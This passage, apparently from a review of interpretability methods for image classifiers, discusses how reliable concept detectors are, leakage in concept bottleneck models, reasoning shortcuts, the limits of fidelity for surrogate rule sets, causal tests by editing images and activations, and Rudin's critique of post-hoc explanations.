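The divergence d measures how different the two sets of images are. Ω accounts for the limited number of examples, and λ is the lowest combined error that any single detector could achieve on both sets. Schmalwasser and colleagues assume that λ is negligible because the concept has the same meaning in both sets, but one weighted sum of activations may be too simple to recognise stripes on both wallpaper and zebras.

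To estimate d, they train another small classifier to tell the two sets apart by their activations. If its error rate is ε, then d is about 2(1 − 2ε). At ε = 0.5, the classifier does no better than chance, so d is 0 and the activations don't distinguish the two sets. At ε = 0.1, d is 1.6, which adds 0.8 to the bound. Since a concept error can't exceed 1, the bound then guarantees almost nothing, but d can still help a builder choose between concept data sets.

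The divergence estimate worked well for this purpose. Its correlation with the actual loss of concept accuracy was above 0.9 on Elements and above 0.85 between CUB and Broden, where the researchers matched concepts such as CUB's "bill" and Broden's "beak". The estimate needs no concept labels for the task's images. However, the CUB–Broden detectors were trained on positive examples from one data set and negative examples from the other. They could partly learn to tell the data sets apart instead of the concept, which may have strengthened the correlation.

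### Labels that are wrong in a consistent way

Labelling the task's own images with a vision-language model avoids the shift but introduces the model's mistakes. Schmalwasser and colleagues find that the pattern of these mistakes matters as well as their number. For detectors made of weighted sums, training on the machine's labels gives the same result as training on the true ones if the average of

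(machine's label − true label) × activation

is zero for every concept and every activation.

Suppose one activation is high whenever an image contains water. If the labelling model wrongly reports a boat in one picture of a lake and misses a boat in another, the errors are +1 and −1, which cancel. But if it reports a boat in every picture with water, all its errors are +1 and occur when the activation is high, so they cannot average out. The detector then learns to label water as "boat", and training on more images labelled the same way would only reinforce the mistake.

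The Elements experiment fits this account. When a quarter of the true labels were changed at random, the detectors were still right about 98% of the concepts. But the errors of CLIP, DINOv3 and Grounding DINO correlated with particular activations, both on Elements and for the first 50 concepts of CUB. Faithfulness held for concepts that a model labelled perfectly, as Grounding DINO did with "triangle" and "blue".

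Schmalwasser and colleagues suggest using the average correlation to choose a labelling model. By this criterion they recommend Grounding DINO, which had the lowest average at 0.142, compared with 0.152 for CLIP and 0.155 for DINOv3. Yet the oracle classifier did far worse with Grounding DINO's labels than with the others. The average correlation is a poor basis for the choice because the differences are small and the average does not reflect how large the errors are. Measuring the errors also requires true labels for some images, and a builder who has those can instead check how often each detector finds its concept.

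### Leakage

Even a detector that always gives the right yes-or-no answer can convey more information than its name suggests. Suppose a classifier has to distinguish T-shirts, pullovers and shirts, and the only concept is "top". All three are tops, so if they are equally common, a classifier given only the correct yes-or-no answer can't exceed 33% accuracy. But suppose the detector scores T-shirts at 0.90, pullovers at 0.95 and shirts at 0.99. The final classifier can then use these scores to classify every item correctly. All three predictions would come with the same explanation, "it is a top", which doesn't explain why the classifier chose one class over the others.

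The example adapts one from *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (Kalampalikis, Gupta and colleagues, 2025), which defines leakage as the accuracy a model gains over the best predictor that uses the true concepts. In the example, leakage is 67 percentage points. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of leakage. In task leakage, a concept's representation contains more information about the class than the true concept does, as with the tops. In inter-concept leakage, it contains extra information about another concept, for example if the score for "black wings" also reveals the shape of the beak.

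Leakage and unfaithfulness can occur separately. When Schmalwasser and colleagues trained detectors on the task's own images, the concept error was zero, but a published leakage measure was 0.56, where 0 means no leakage. With the oracle classifier, the same measure is zero by definition, however wrong the concepts are.

Thresholding the scores removes the information carried in their decimals. A threshold of 0.5 turns all three garments into "top: true", but at 0.97 only shirts qualify, so the predicate named "top" now detects shirts. A builder who adjusts thresholds to improve fidelity can cause this without noticing. Sinha and Zhang report that binary concepts leak more than continuous ones, citing a 2021 paper that Espinosa Zarlenga cites as evidence that continuous scores leak. The garment example and most other recent work support Espinosa Zarlenga's view.

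### Should builders remove leakage?

The usual position is that extracted symbols should mean what their names say, partly so that experts can correct them. A doctor who sees that a model has missed a bone spur can set that concept to "present" and expect a better diagnosis. But if the concept's score also carries hidden information, overwriting the score destroys that information and may make the diagnosis worse. In the garment example, correcting "top" from 0.90 to 1 could change the prediction from T-shirt to shirt. Critics of hidden information also argue that people cannot reconstruct a decision from concepts that only partly determine it, and that the hidden information may include accidental patterns that fail on new data.

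Espinosa Zarlenga agrees that leakage can do harm but rejects the goal of eliminating it. Most real concept sets are incomplete. A model that has to recognise reptiles but has no concept for scales will fail unless the missing information reaches the final classifier some other way. He calls leakage benign if it meets two conditions:

- The representation contains everything the image reveals about the class that the named concepts do not.
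- The information about each named concept stays in a separate component, which an expert can overwrite without disturbing the rest.

To encourage both, he adds a term to the training loss that penalises wrong class predictions when all the concept scores are replaced with their true values. He proves that, under certain assumptions, minimising this term satisfies the first condition. For the second, he hypothesises that networks tend to learn simple solutions and that keeping each concept in its own place is simpler than encoding it again elsewhere.

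He tested the idea on CUB with only 22 of its 112 concepts. A model with 500 additional unnamed values was right 73.31% of the time, compared with 47.61% for a model without leakage. The two models recognised the concepts about equally well, and the model with unnamed values also improved when it received correct concept values. For each species, he compared the five largest concept weights in the two models, and on average 4.31 of the five were for the same concepts. Two models without leakage that had different random starting points shared 4.45.

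This is a good case for leakage in a classifier that people will use for its predictions, but a weaker one for leakage in a surrogate, whose purpose is to explain an existing classifier. The two accuracies imply that on at least 25.7% of photographs the leaky model was right and the other was wrong. On most of these, the leaky model was probably right because of the unnamed values, which an explanation by named concepts would leave out. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that a partial explanation is still useful, and that a leak-free model with the same concepts explains no more.

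His proposal suggests a sensible compromise for rules. If the named predicates are not enough, the builder can add unnamed ones, such as "filter 212", as separate conditions. The reader can then see which part of the rule nobody has interpreted, which isn't visible when the extra information leaks through the decimals of the "top" score. Kalampalikis and colleagues similarly keep the extra information separate. They also fix in advance which concepts may influence which classes, so that "T-shirt" can depend on "top" but not on an unrelated concept.

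### Learning medical rules from binary concepts

*Learning Concept-Driven Logical Rules for Interpretable and Generalizable Medical Image Classification* (Gao, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) presents the Concept Rule Learner. A convolutional network estimates the probability of each concept, and the system rounds each probability to 0 or 1 to reduce leakage. Two layers of AND and OR units combine the rounded values into rules. Each rule that applies adds its weights to the class scores, and the system predicts the class with the highest total.

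True-or-false connections cannot change gradually during training, so the system also keeps a continuous version. For an AND unit, it multiplies a factor

1 − w(1 − n)

for every concept, where n is the concept's value and w, between 0 and 1, is the strength of the connection. If w is 0, the factor is 1 and the concept has no influence. If w is 1, the factor equals n, so a missing concept makes the whole product 0. A further function keeps the training signal from vanishing when many factors are small.

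Gao and colleagues tested the system on skin photographs with 48 concepts labelled by dermatologists and on images of white blood cells with 24 attributes. The rules resemble medical knowledge. In the rules, for example, lymphocytes have a round nucleus that fills much of the cell, and ulcers and crusts count towards "malignant". Accuracy was 75.95% for skin and 98.67% for blood cells. The best competing models, which use continuous concepts, reached 76.47% and 99.57%, and a model with binary concepts but no logical layers reached 73.51% and 98.22%.

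They then applied the skin models to the Diverse Dermatology Images, a data set that none of the models had seen:

| Model | Accuracy | Drop in accuracy | F1 | Drop in F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept Rule Learner | 73.46% | 2.49 | 63.42% | 12.48 |
| Binary concepts without logical layers | 63.77% | 9.74 | 56.96% | 16.47 |
| Best models with continuous concepts | 64.25% | 12.12 | 59.66% | 16.17 |

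The last row combines the highest accuracy and the highest F1, which belong to two different models. Gao and colleagues emphasise the small drop in accuracy, but F1, which gives more weight to rarer classes, fell by 12.48 points. The system still did better than the others, by nine points in accuracy but less than four in F1. A gap of ten points between accuracy and F1 usually means a model is much better at recognising the more common class.

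The results also don't show that the concepts match their names. On the skin photographs, concept accuracy was 92.80%, but concept F1 was only 52.39%, below the 59.44% of an ordinary concept bottleneck model. Most of the 48 concepts are probably absent from most photographs, so an ulcer detector can have high accuracy and still miss many ulcers. A doctor may therefore approve a rule about ulcers even though its "ulcer" predicate is unreliable. The system also learns from the true diagnoses rather than another classifier's outputs, so it would need different training labels to serve as a surrogate.

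### Reasoning shortcuts

Shift, label errors and leakage can affect detectors trained on concept labels. Without such labels, the problem is more basic, because the rules and final answers may not determine what the concepts mean. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2026) reviews this problem for systems that recognise concepts with a neural network and then apply logical rules to them to reach an answer. The paper uses the term "reasoning shortcut" for cases where such a system predicts accurately and satisfies its rules but gives the concepts the wrong meaning.

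Their main example is a car that must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light. The car is trained on camera images paired with the correct action, but the images aren't labeled to show which contain pedestrians. Suppose its "red light" detector responds to pedestrians and its "pedestrian" detector to red lights. The rule returns "stop" for either, so the car always takes the right action. More images of the same kind wouldn't expose the mistake, because the rule treats the two concepts alike. The car would also act correctly if the "red light" detector responded to both and the "pedestrian" detector to neither.

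The mistake becomes dangerous when the rule changes. Suppose a new rule lets the car proceed in an emergency if no pedestrian is on the road. A car that records pedestrians as red lights would record no pedestrian and drive on, even with someone on the road.

In other tasks, more varied data can help. Marconato and colleagues describe a system trained on pairs of handwritten digits labeled only with their sum. If the training set contains only 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5, the system could read the first pair as 3 and 6 and the second as 1 and 4, and both sums would still be correct. Adding the example 4 + 2 = 6 would rule out this reading, since the system would calculate 3 + 4 = 7.

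Whether a surrogate has this problem depends on how its detectors are trained. Rabold and colleagues trained theirs on outlines of eyes, noses and mouths, so the labels fixed each detector's meaning before any rule existed. Label-free CBM trains its detectors on CLIP's scores, which also tie each detector to a concept, but the detectors can inherit CLIP's mistakes. The risk is greatest when the detectors and rules are trained together and only rewarded for agreeing with the classifier. With the rule "bedroom if bed or pillow", for example, the "bed" detector could learn to be true for all and only the images that the classifier calls bedrooms, while the "pillow" detector is always false. Fidelity would be 100%, but neither detector would detect the object it is named after. If the system can also choose the rules, it has more ways to match the classifier with the wrong concepts.

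Labeling the concepts in a modest number of well-chosen images can reveal many of these errors. For the car, useful images show a pedestrian without a red light, or a red light without a pedestrian. For the bedroom rule, they show a bed in a furniture shop, or a bedroom with the bed out of view. Ordinary test images are less helpful because the concepts in them usually occur together.

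## Does agreement with the classifier show that the rules give its reasons?

Even if the naming problem is solved, so that a predicate called "horns" is true exactly when an image shows horns, the rules may agree with the classifier on nearly every test image and still lack causal faithfulness. Causal faithfulness is the degree to which the classifier's output depends on the conditions in the rules. If the rules and the classifier are both usually right, they must usually agree, whatever conditions the rules contain.

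### How much agreement follows from accuracy

Let the classifier be right on a share a of the test images and the rules on a share b. The two agree whenever both are right, so they can disagree only on images that at least one of them gets wrong. The classifier's errors make up 1 − a of the images and the rules' errors 1 − b. Disagreement is therefore at most (1 − a) + (1 − b), which means that

fidelity ≥ a + b − 1.

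If both are right 99% of the time, fidelity is at least 98%, even if they use entirely different evidence.

The ship classifier that responded to open water was one such case. In a second invented example, both the classifier and the rules make mistakes. Half of 1,000 photographs show cows, and the classifier outputs "cow" whenever it detects a pasture. Five of the cows are on a beach and five of the other photographs show an empty pasture, so the classifier is right 99% of the time. The surrogate's rule is "cow if horns". It misses five hornless cows on pastures and accepts five goats in a stable, so it is also right 99% of the time. The two disagree only on these twenty photographs, so fidelity is 98%, the lowest value the bound allows.

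The Picasso networks classified more than 99% of images correctly, so any correct description of the difference between faces and scrambled faces would have agreed with them about as often as the rules that Rabold and colleagues learned did. Equally accurate models often rely on different features. This is called the Rashomon effect, a name that Vidal and Ferry credit to the statistician Leo Breiman.

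### Fidelity on the classifier's errors

The simplest further check is to measure the rules' fidelity on the images the classifier gets wrong, where accurate rules don't automatically agree with it. This requires no new images. In the cow example, the rule disagrees with the classifier on all ten of the classifier's errors, so its fidelity on them is 0%.

With two classes, anyone can calculate this figure from the two accuracies and the fidelity φ. Adding the two error rates counts shared errors twice and all other errors once. The other errors are exactly the disagreements, so

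shared errors = ½ [(1 − a) + (1 − b) − (1 − φ)].

Dividing by 1 − a gives the share of the classifier's errors that the surrogate repeats. The table shows this share for the four tasks on which Craven and Shavlik tested TREPAN.

| Task | Fidelity | Lowest fidelity the accuracies allow | Network's errors that the tree repeats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 94.1% | 66.3% | 90% |
| DNA promoters | 85.7% | 78.2% | 40% |
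| Protein-coding DNA | 92.4% | 85.5% | 58% |
| Congressional voting | 95.9% | 83.0% | 83% |

The trees for heart disease and protein-coding DNA have similar fidelity, but the heart disease tree repeats a much larger share of its network's mistakes. A tree whose errors were unrelated to its network's would repeat only 9% to 18% of the network's mistakes, depending on the task. All four trees repeat more than that, so they have something in common with their networks, but not necessarily the same reasoning. Some examples are hard for any model, and unrelated models often fail on the same ones.

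A correction for chance agreement does not solve the problem. The usual one is Cohen's kappa,

κ = (fidelity − chance) ÷ (1 − chance),

where "chance" is how often the two models would agree if each gave its answers in random order. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) includes κ among four tests for a faithful surrogate, in order to exclude rules that reach the right accuracy on different examples from the model. For two very accurate models it hardly does so. In the cow example, chance agreement is 50% and κ is 0.96.

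### Images on which the cues conflict

Photographs of cows on beaches distinguish the two explanations, but a test set may have few or none. In *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*, Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026) built a task with no such distinguishing images. Each image has three handwritten digits: a pointer, a left digit and a right digit. Digits from 5 to 9 count as large. A small pointer selects the left digit and a large pointer selects the right one. The label is 1 if the selected digit is large. For example, if the pointer is 2, the left digit is 8 and the right digit is 3, the pointer selects the 8 and the label is 1.

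The digits in the original images are also coloured, with large digits close to red and small ones close to green. A network can therefore solve the task by shape or by colour, and ordinary test images cannot be used to tell which it uses. Convolutional networks trained on 60,000 of these images made no errors on new ones. Khanzadeh and colleagues then edited one digit at a time. Judged by shape, the networks were wrong on 26% of the edited images, as often as a rule based on colour, so they had learned colour.

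A surrogate that stated the task's rule in terms of shape, with perfectly accurate predicates, would therefore have had 100% fidelity on the original images and 74% on the edited ones. When one training digit in ten had a random colour, the networks' disagreement with the shape rule fell to 3%.

Khanzadeh and colleagues also developed a method for choosing the edits. They wanted to find out which of many small, readable models correctly describes a network. Each candidate has one value per digit, which may depend on the digit's size, its colour or both, and calculates the output from the value of the selected digit. The procedure is as follows:

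1. Keep every candidate that fits the unedited images.
2. Find the smallest edit for which two remaining candidates predict outputs more than 0.05 apart.
3. Run the network on the edited image and discard the candidates that predicted its output wrongly.
4. Stop when no permitted edit could separate the remaining candidates.

If the set contained a correct candidate at the start, every remaining candidate must then predict the network's output to within 0.05 on every permitted edit, including untested ones. When only moderate edits were permitted, the procedure needed an average of 13.6 edits per image. The guarantee held in all 1,728 runs in which the set contained a correct candidate.

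This is the clearest recent demonstration that an explanation can agree perfectly with a classifier on ordinary images and still be wrong. However, the explanations tested differ considerably from the surrogates described earlier. The candidates were small causal models, not rules learned by a program such as Aleph, and most of the audited networks had been built with one unit per digit to match those models.

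### Editing one concept at a time

The same idea applies to photographs. An auditor changes one concept in an image, leaves everything else alone, and checks whether the classifier's output changes as the rule predicts. Averaged over many images, the result is the causal concept effect,

E[f(x with the concept)] − E[f(x without it)],

where f here stands for the classifier's score for a class. *Faithful Action-unit Causal Reasoning for Counterfactually Faithful Emotion Explanations* (2026) contrasts this effect with the sensitivity that TCAV measures, which it calls correlational. To test a whole rule set, the auditor can measure fidelity again on the edited images. If someone erases the horns from a photograph of a cow on a pasture, the rule "cow if horns" no longer applies, but the classifier's answer is still "cow".

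*OCCAM* (2026) removes one concept at a time from a photograph and records how much the class score drops. It needs no access to the network's activations. It found usable regions in 99.6% of images, compared with 82.0% for an earlier method, CE-FAM. VisionLogic's random-noise test, described earlier, works similarly.

Blanking out part of an image, such as a cow's head, can lower the classifier's score simply because the classifier was never trained on images with blank patches. *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (2026) points to ROAR, an earlier test that retrains the model on altered images to separate this effect from the region's importance. Retraining doesn't help someone audit a classifier already in use, because it produces a different classifier. A simpler control is to blank out a patch of the same size elsewhere in the image and compare the two drops in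 score.

Generated images look more natural, but they may change too much. *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* (2025) alters portraits to estimate whether a change is enough to alter a classifier's output. In its causal model, people who are not young are more likely to have grey hair and glasses, so a portrait altered to make someone older may gain both. Such a portrait is suitable for testing how the classifier would classify the same person in old age. But to find out whether the classifier responds to wrinkles or to glasses, the auditor needs portraits that differ in only one of them.

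### Intervening on activations

When a rule's conditions are filters, researchers can change the filters directly. In *Representation as a Bottleneck for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Chouman, Sasaki and colleagues (2026) did this with a 224-filter convolutional network that classified CIFAR-10 images. For each class, they selected eight filters that responded more selectively to that class than to any other.

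They first tested whether the selected filters were sufficient to produce the class, by multiplying their activations by 30, 50 or 70 in images of other classes. The prediction switched to the target class in 76.3% of 270 trials, compared with 6.7% for eight random filters. They then tested whether the filters were necessary, by setting them to zero in images that the network had classified correctly. Accuracy fell by 38.3 percentage points, compared with 3.6 points for random filters. Finzel and colleagues did not compare against random filters when they switched off the filters in CoReX's rules.

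The second test is more informative because it used ordinary images. Activations 30 times their normal size are unlikely to occur with any photograph, so the first test shows how the filters can affect the output, not how they usually do. In the second test, the network still classified 61.7% of the images correctly without the eight filters, so a rule that named only those filters would omit much of what the network uses. For deer, the selected filters mattered only 4.7 points more than random ones.

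Chouman and colleagues tested sets of filters, but a rule also specifies how its conditions combine, for example that a bed overrides a mirror. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* describes a test for whole rules, in which researchers intervene on the model to preserve only the components named in the rule, then check whether the rule still matches the model. Researchers could apply this test to NeSyFOLD's rules by holding every filter the rules don't name at its average activation and measuring fidelity again.

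Editing images and intervening on activations can lead to different conclusions. Khanzadeh and colleagues also built three networks in which the unit for the pointer had no effect, because a second pathway carried the same information. The candidate models correctly predicted how these networks would respond to edited images, but all of them wrongly included the pointer's unit in the calculation. Even when the researchers let the procedure set this unit directly and permitted larger edits, 97% of the runs ended with a false guarantee, because the procedure tests only what the candidates disagree about and they all made the same mistake. Twenty random interventions exposed 69% of the false guarantees.

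The test a surrogate has to pass depends on its use. Testing with edited images is enough for someone who wants to know how the classifier will treat cows on beaches. An engineer who plans to repair the classifier by changing a filter also needs the rules to describe that filter correctly. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), which studies open language models as stand-ins for closed ones, gives similar advice. It found that two models could match in predictions or internal mechanisms without relying on the same parts of the input.

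### Fidelity and the number of rules

A builder could try to capture more of the classifier's behaviour by adding rules, but the recipe in the first section charges for complexity. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, gives a specific version of it for models trained on true labels. With the classifier's outputs in their place, the objective is to minimise

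(1 − fidelity) + λ × size(g),

where fidelity is measured on the training images and the size can be the number of rules. Here λ is the amount of fidelity the builder would give up to have one rule fewer. The table compares three invented rule lists, and the lowest total in each column wins.

| Rules | Fidelity | Total at λ = 0.02 | Total at λ = 0.01 | Total at λ = 0.0005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 88% | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.12 |
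| 8 | 94% | 0.22 | 0.14 | 0.06 |
| 40 | 97% | 0.83 | 0.43 | 0.05 |

*LIMEtree* (2020) proves that a local surrogate tree reaches perfect fidelity if it can have a separate leaf for every combination of its yes-or-no features, and compares this to extreme overfitting. With 20 features, the tree would have more than a million leaves. A global surrogate that large could still only reach the highest fidelity its symbols allow.

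A penalty on size also removes the most revealing rules first. At λ = 0.01, a rule is worth adding only if it corrects the surrogate's output on at least 1% of the images. In the cow example, an exception for the five cows on the beach would correct only 0.5%, so the objective would leave it out, even though those photographs are the best evidence that the classifier depends on the background. *A Unified Approach to Extract Interpretable Rules from Tree Ensembles* (2024) advises against judging a method by a single point on the trade-off between fidelity and readability. For image classifiers, it would also help to report fidelity on unusual groups of images, because the overall figure conceals it.

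### Rudin's objection

Rudin argues that people should not use surrogates to justify black boxes in high-stakes decisions. If a surrogate agrees with the original model 90% of the time, a tenth of its explanations are wrong, and users who don't know which ones can't rely on any of them. If it agreed completely, people could use it instead of the original. She adds that even a surrogate with nearly identical outputs may use different features.

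Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica approximated it with a linear model, found that this model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race too. But age and criminal history are correlated with race, so a surrogate may use race even if the original does not. Rudin suggests calling surrogates "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations. She also presents a list of three rules about age, sex and previous offences that predicts arrests about as accurately as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. One policy she suggests would ban black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions wherever an equally accurate interpretable model exists.

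One reply is that many black boxes are already in use and somebody has to examine them. Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025), in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, argue that an approximate explanation can still give doctors a functional understanding of a system, for instance by helping them predict how changing the input would change the output. They cite a study in which radiologists working with an AI system and its heatmaps were 4.7 percentage points more accurate at finding lung lesions than the system alone. They also note that doctors rely on the explanations of human experts, which often don't describe how those experts reached their judgements.

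None of this evidence comes from rules extracted from an image classifier. Fidelity alone is also not enough to support the argument. A doctor who uses a rule to predict how changing a finding would affect the classifier's output will be wrong if the classifier ignores that finding. The reply therefore holds for surrogates that have passed tests with edited images.

*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022) points out that a company that has to explain its own system can choose, from many possible local explanations, the one that suits it best. It concludes that testing the system's decisions directly is usually better. A global rule set from an independent auditor would avoid the conflict of interest, and it can suggest which decisions to test, as the bedroom rule did with sinks. The rule then only has to be a good guess, because how the classifier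 labels the new photographs will confirm or refute it.

The other reply concerns Rudin's claim that a perfect surrogate would make the original model unnecessary. The claim is true of a surrogate for COMPAS, because the surrogate can read a defendant's age from a form. But the face rules of Rabold and colleagues need detectors for noses and mouths, and those detectors take their input from the classifier's own layers, so even with perfect fidelity the rules could replace only the last part of the network.

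Rudin could answer that people should then replace the classifier with the detectors and rules. That would be reasonable if the combination were accurate enough, but high fidelity doesn't guarantee that it is. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, studied networks that predict numbers and found surrogates that matched the networks closely but lost their advantage over simpler models. Several of these surrogates were less accurate than linear models trained directly on the data.

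Rudin's case is strongest for tabular data. She writes that simple models often match complex ones when the data have meaningful features, and her three rules use such features. For computer vision, she acknowledges that deep learning has greatly improved performance, and claims only that some forms of interpretability can be built in without losing accuracy.

### Networks that can be read exactly

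A third position is that builders should train networks from which people can read a formula without any approximation. *From* that point on there would be no surrogate whose fidelity anyone had to measure. *Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended* does this with a logic in which truth values range from 0 to 1:

- "x and y" is max(0, x + y − 1)
- "x or y" is min(1, x + y)
- "not x" is 1 − x

A network unit can calculate exactly these values. It multiplies each input by a weight of 1, 0 or −1, adds the results and a whole-number offset, and limits the total to between 0 and 1. With two inputs, weights of 1 and an offset of −1, it computes "and", so inputs of 0.9 and 0.8 give 0.7. With an offset of 0, it computes "or". If every unit has a suitable combination of weights and offset, a program can translate the network into a formula unit by unit.

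Ordinary training produces fractional weights, which are hard to push to whole numbers without ruining the predictions. The paper compares three ways of doing this on six tabular data sets, with ten runs each. Only one formula was exact throughout, "not (body shape or jacket colour)", which came from the artificial benchmark MONK-3. It was right on 97.2% of the test cases, but the ten runs of the same method averaged 71.4%, the highest average for any method on any of the data sets.

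The paper also presents a heart-disease formula that uses five of 22 features and is right for 85.0% of 61 patients. The paper's results table lists an average accuracy of 60.0%, with no variation between runs, for the method that produced this formula. So either the formula comes from an additional run or one of the figures is wrong, and in either case the formula isn't typical of the method.

None of the experiments used images, and all had only two classes. The training method used to get the exact formula also becomes impractical for very large networks. The closest image system described so far is Padalkar and Gupta's modified vision transformer. Its rules are exact because they are its last layer, but the layers that compute the rules' 128 inputs are as hard to read as before.

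An exact formula would remove any doubt about causal faithfulness, since it would be the calculation itself, but it would not supply the symbols. A network of this kind applied directly to a photograph would give a formula about pixel values such as "red, row 112, column 87". A reader could check every step without learning whether the classifier responds to noses.
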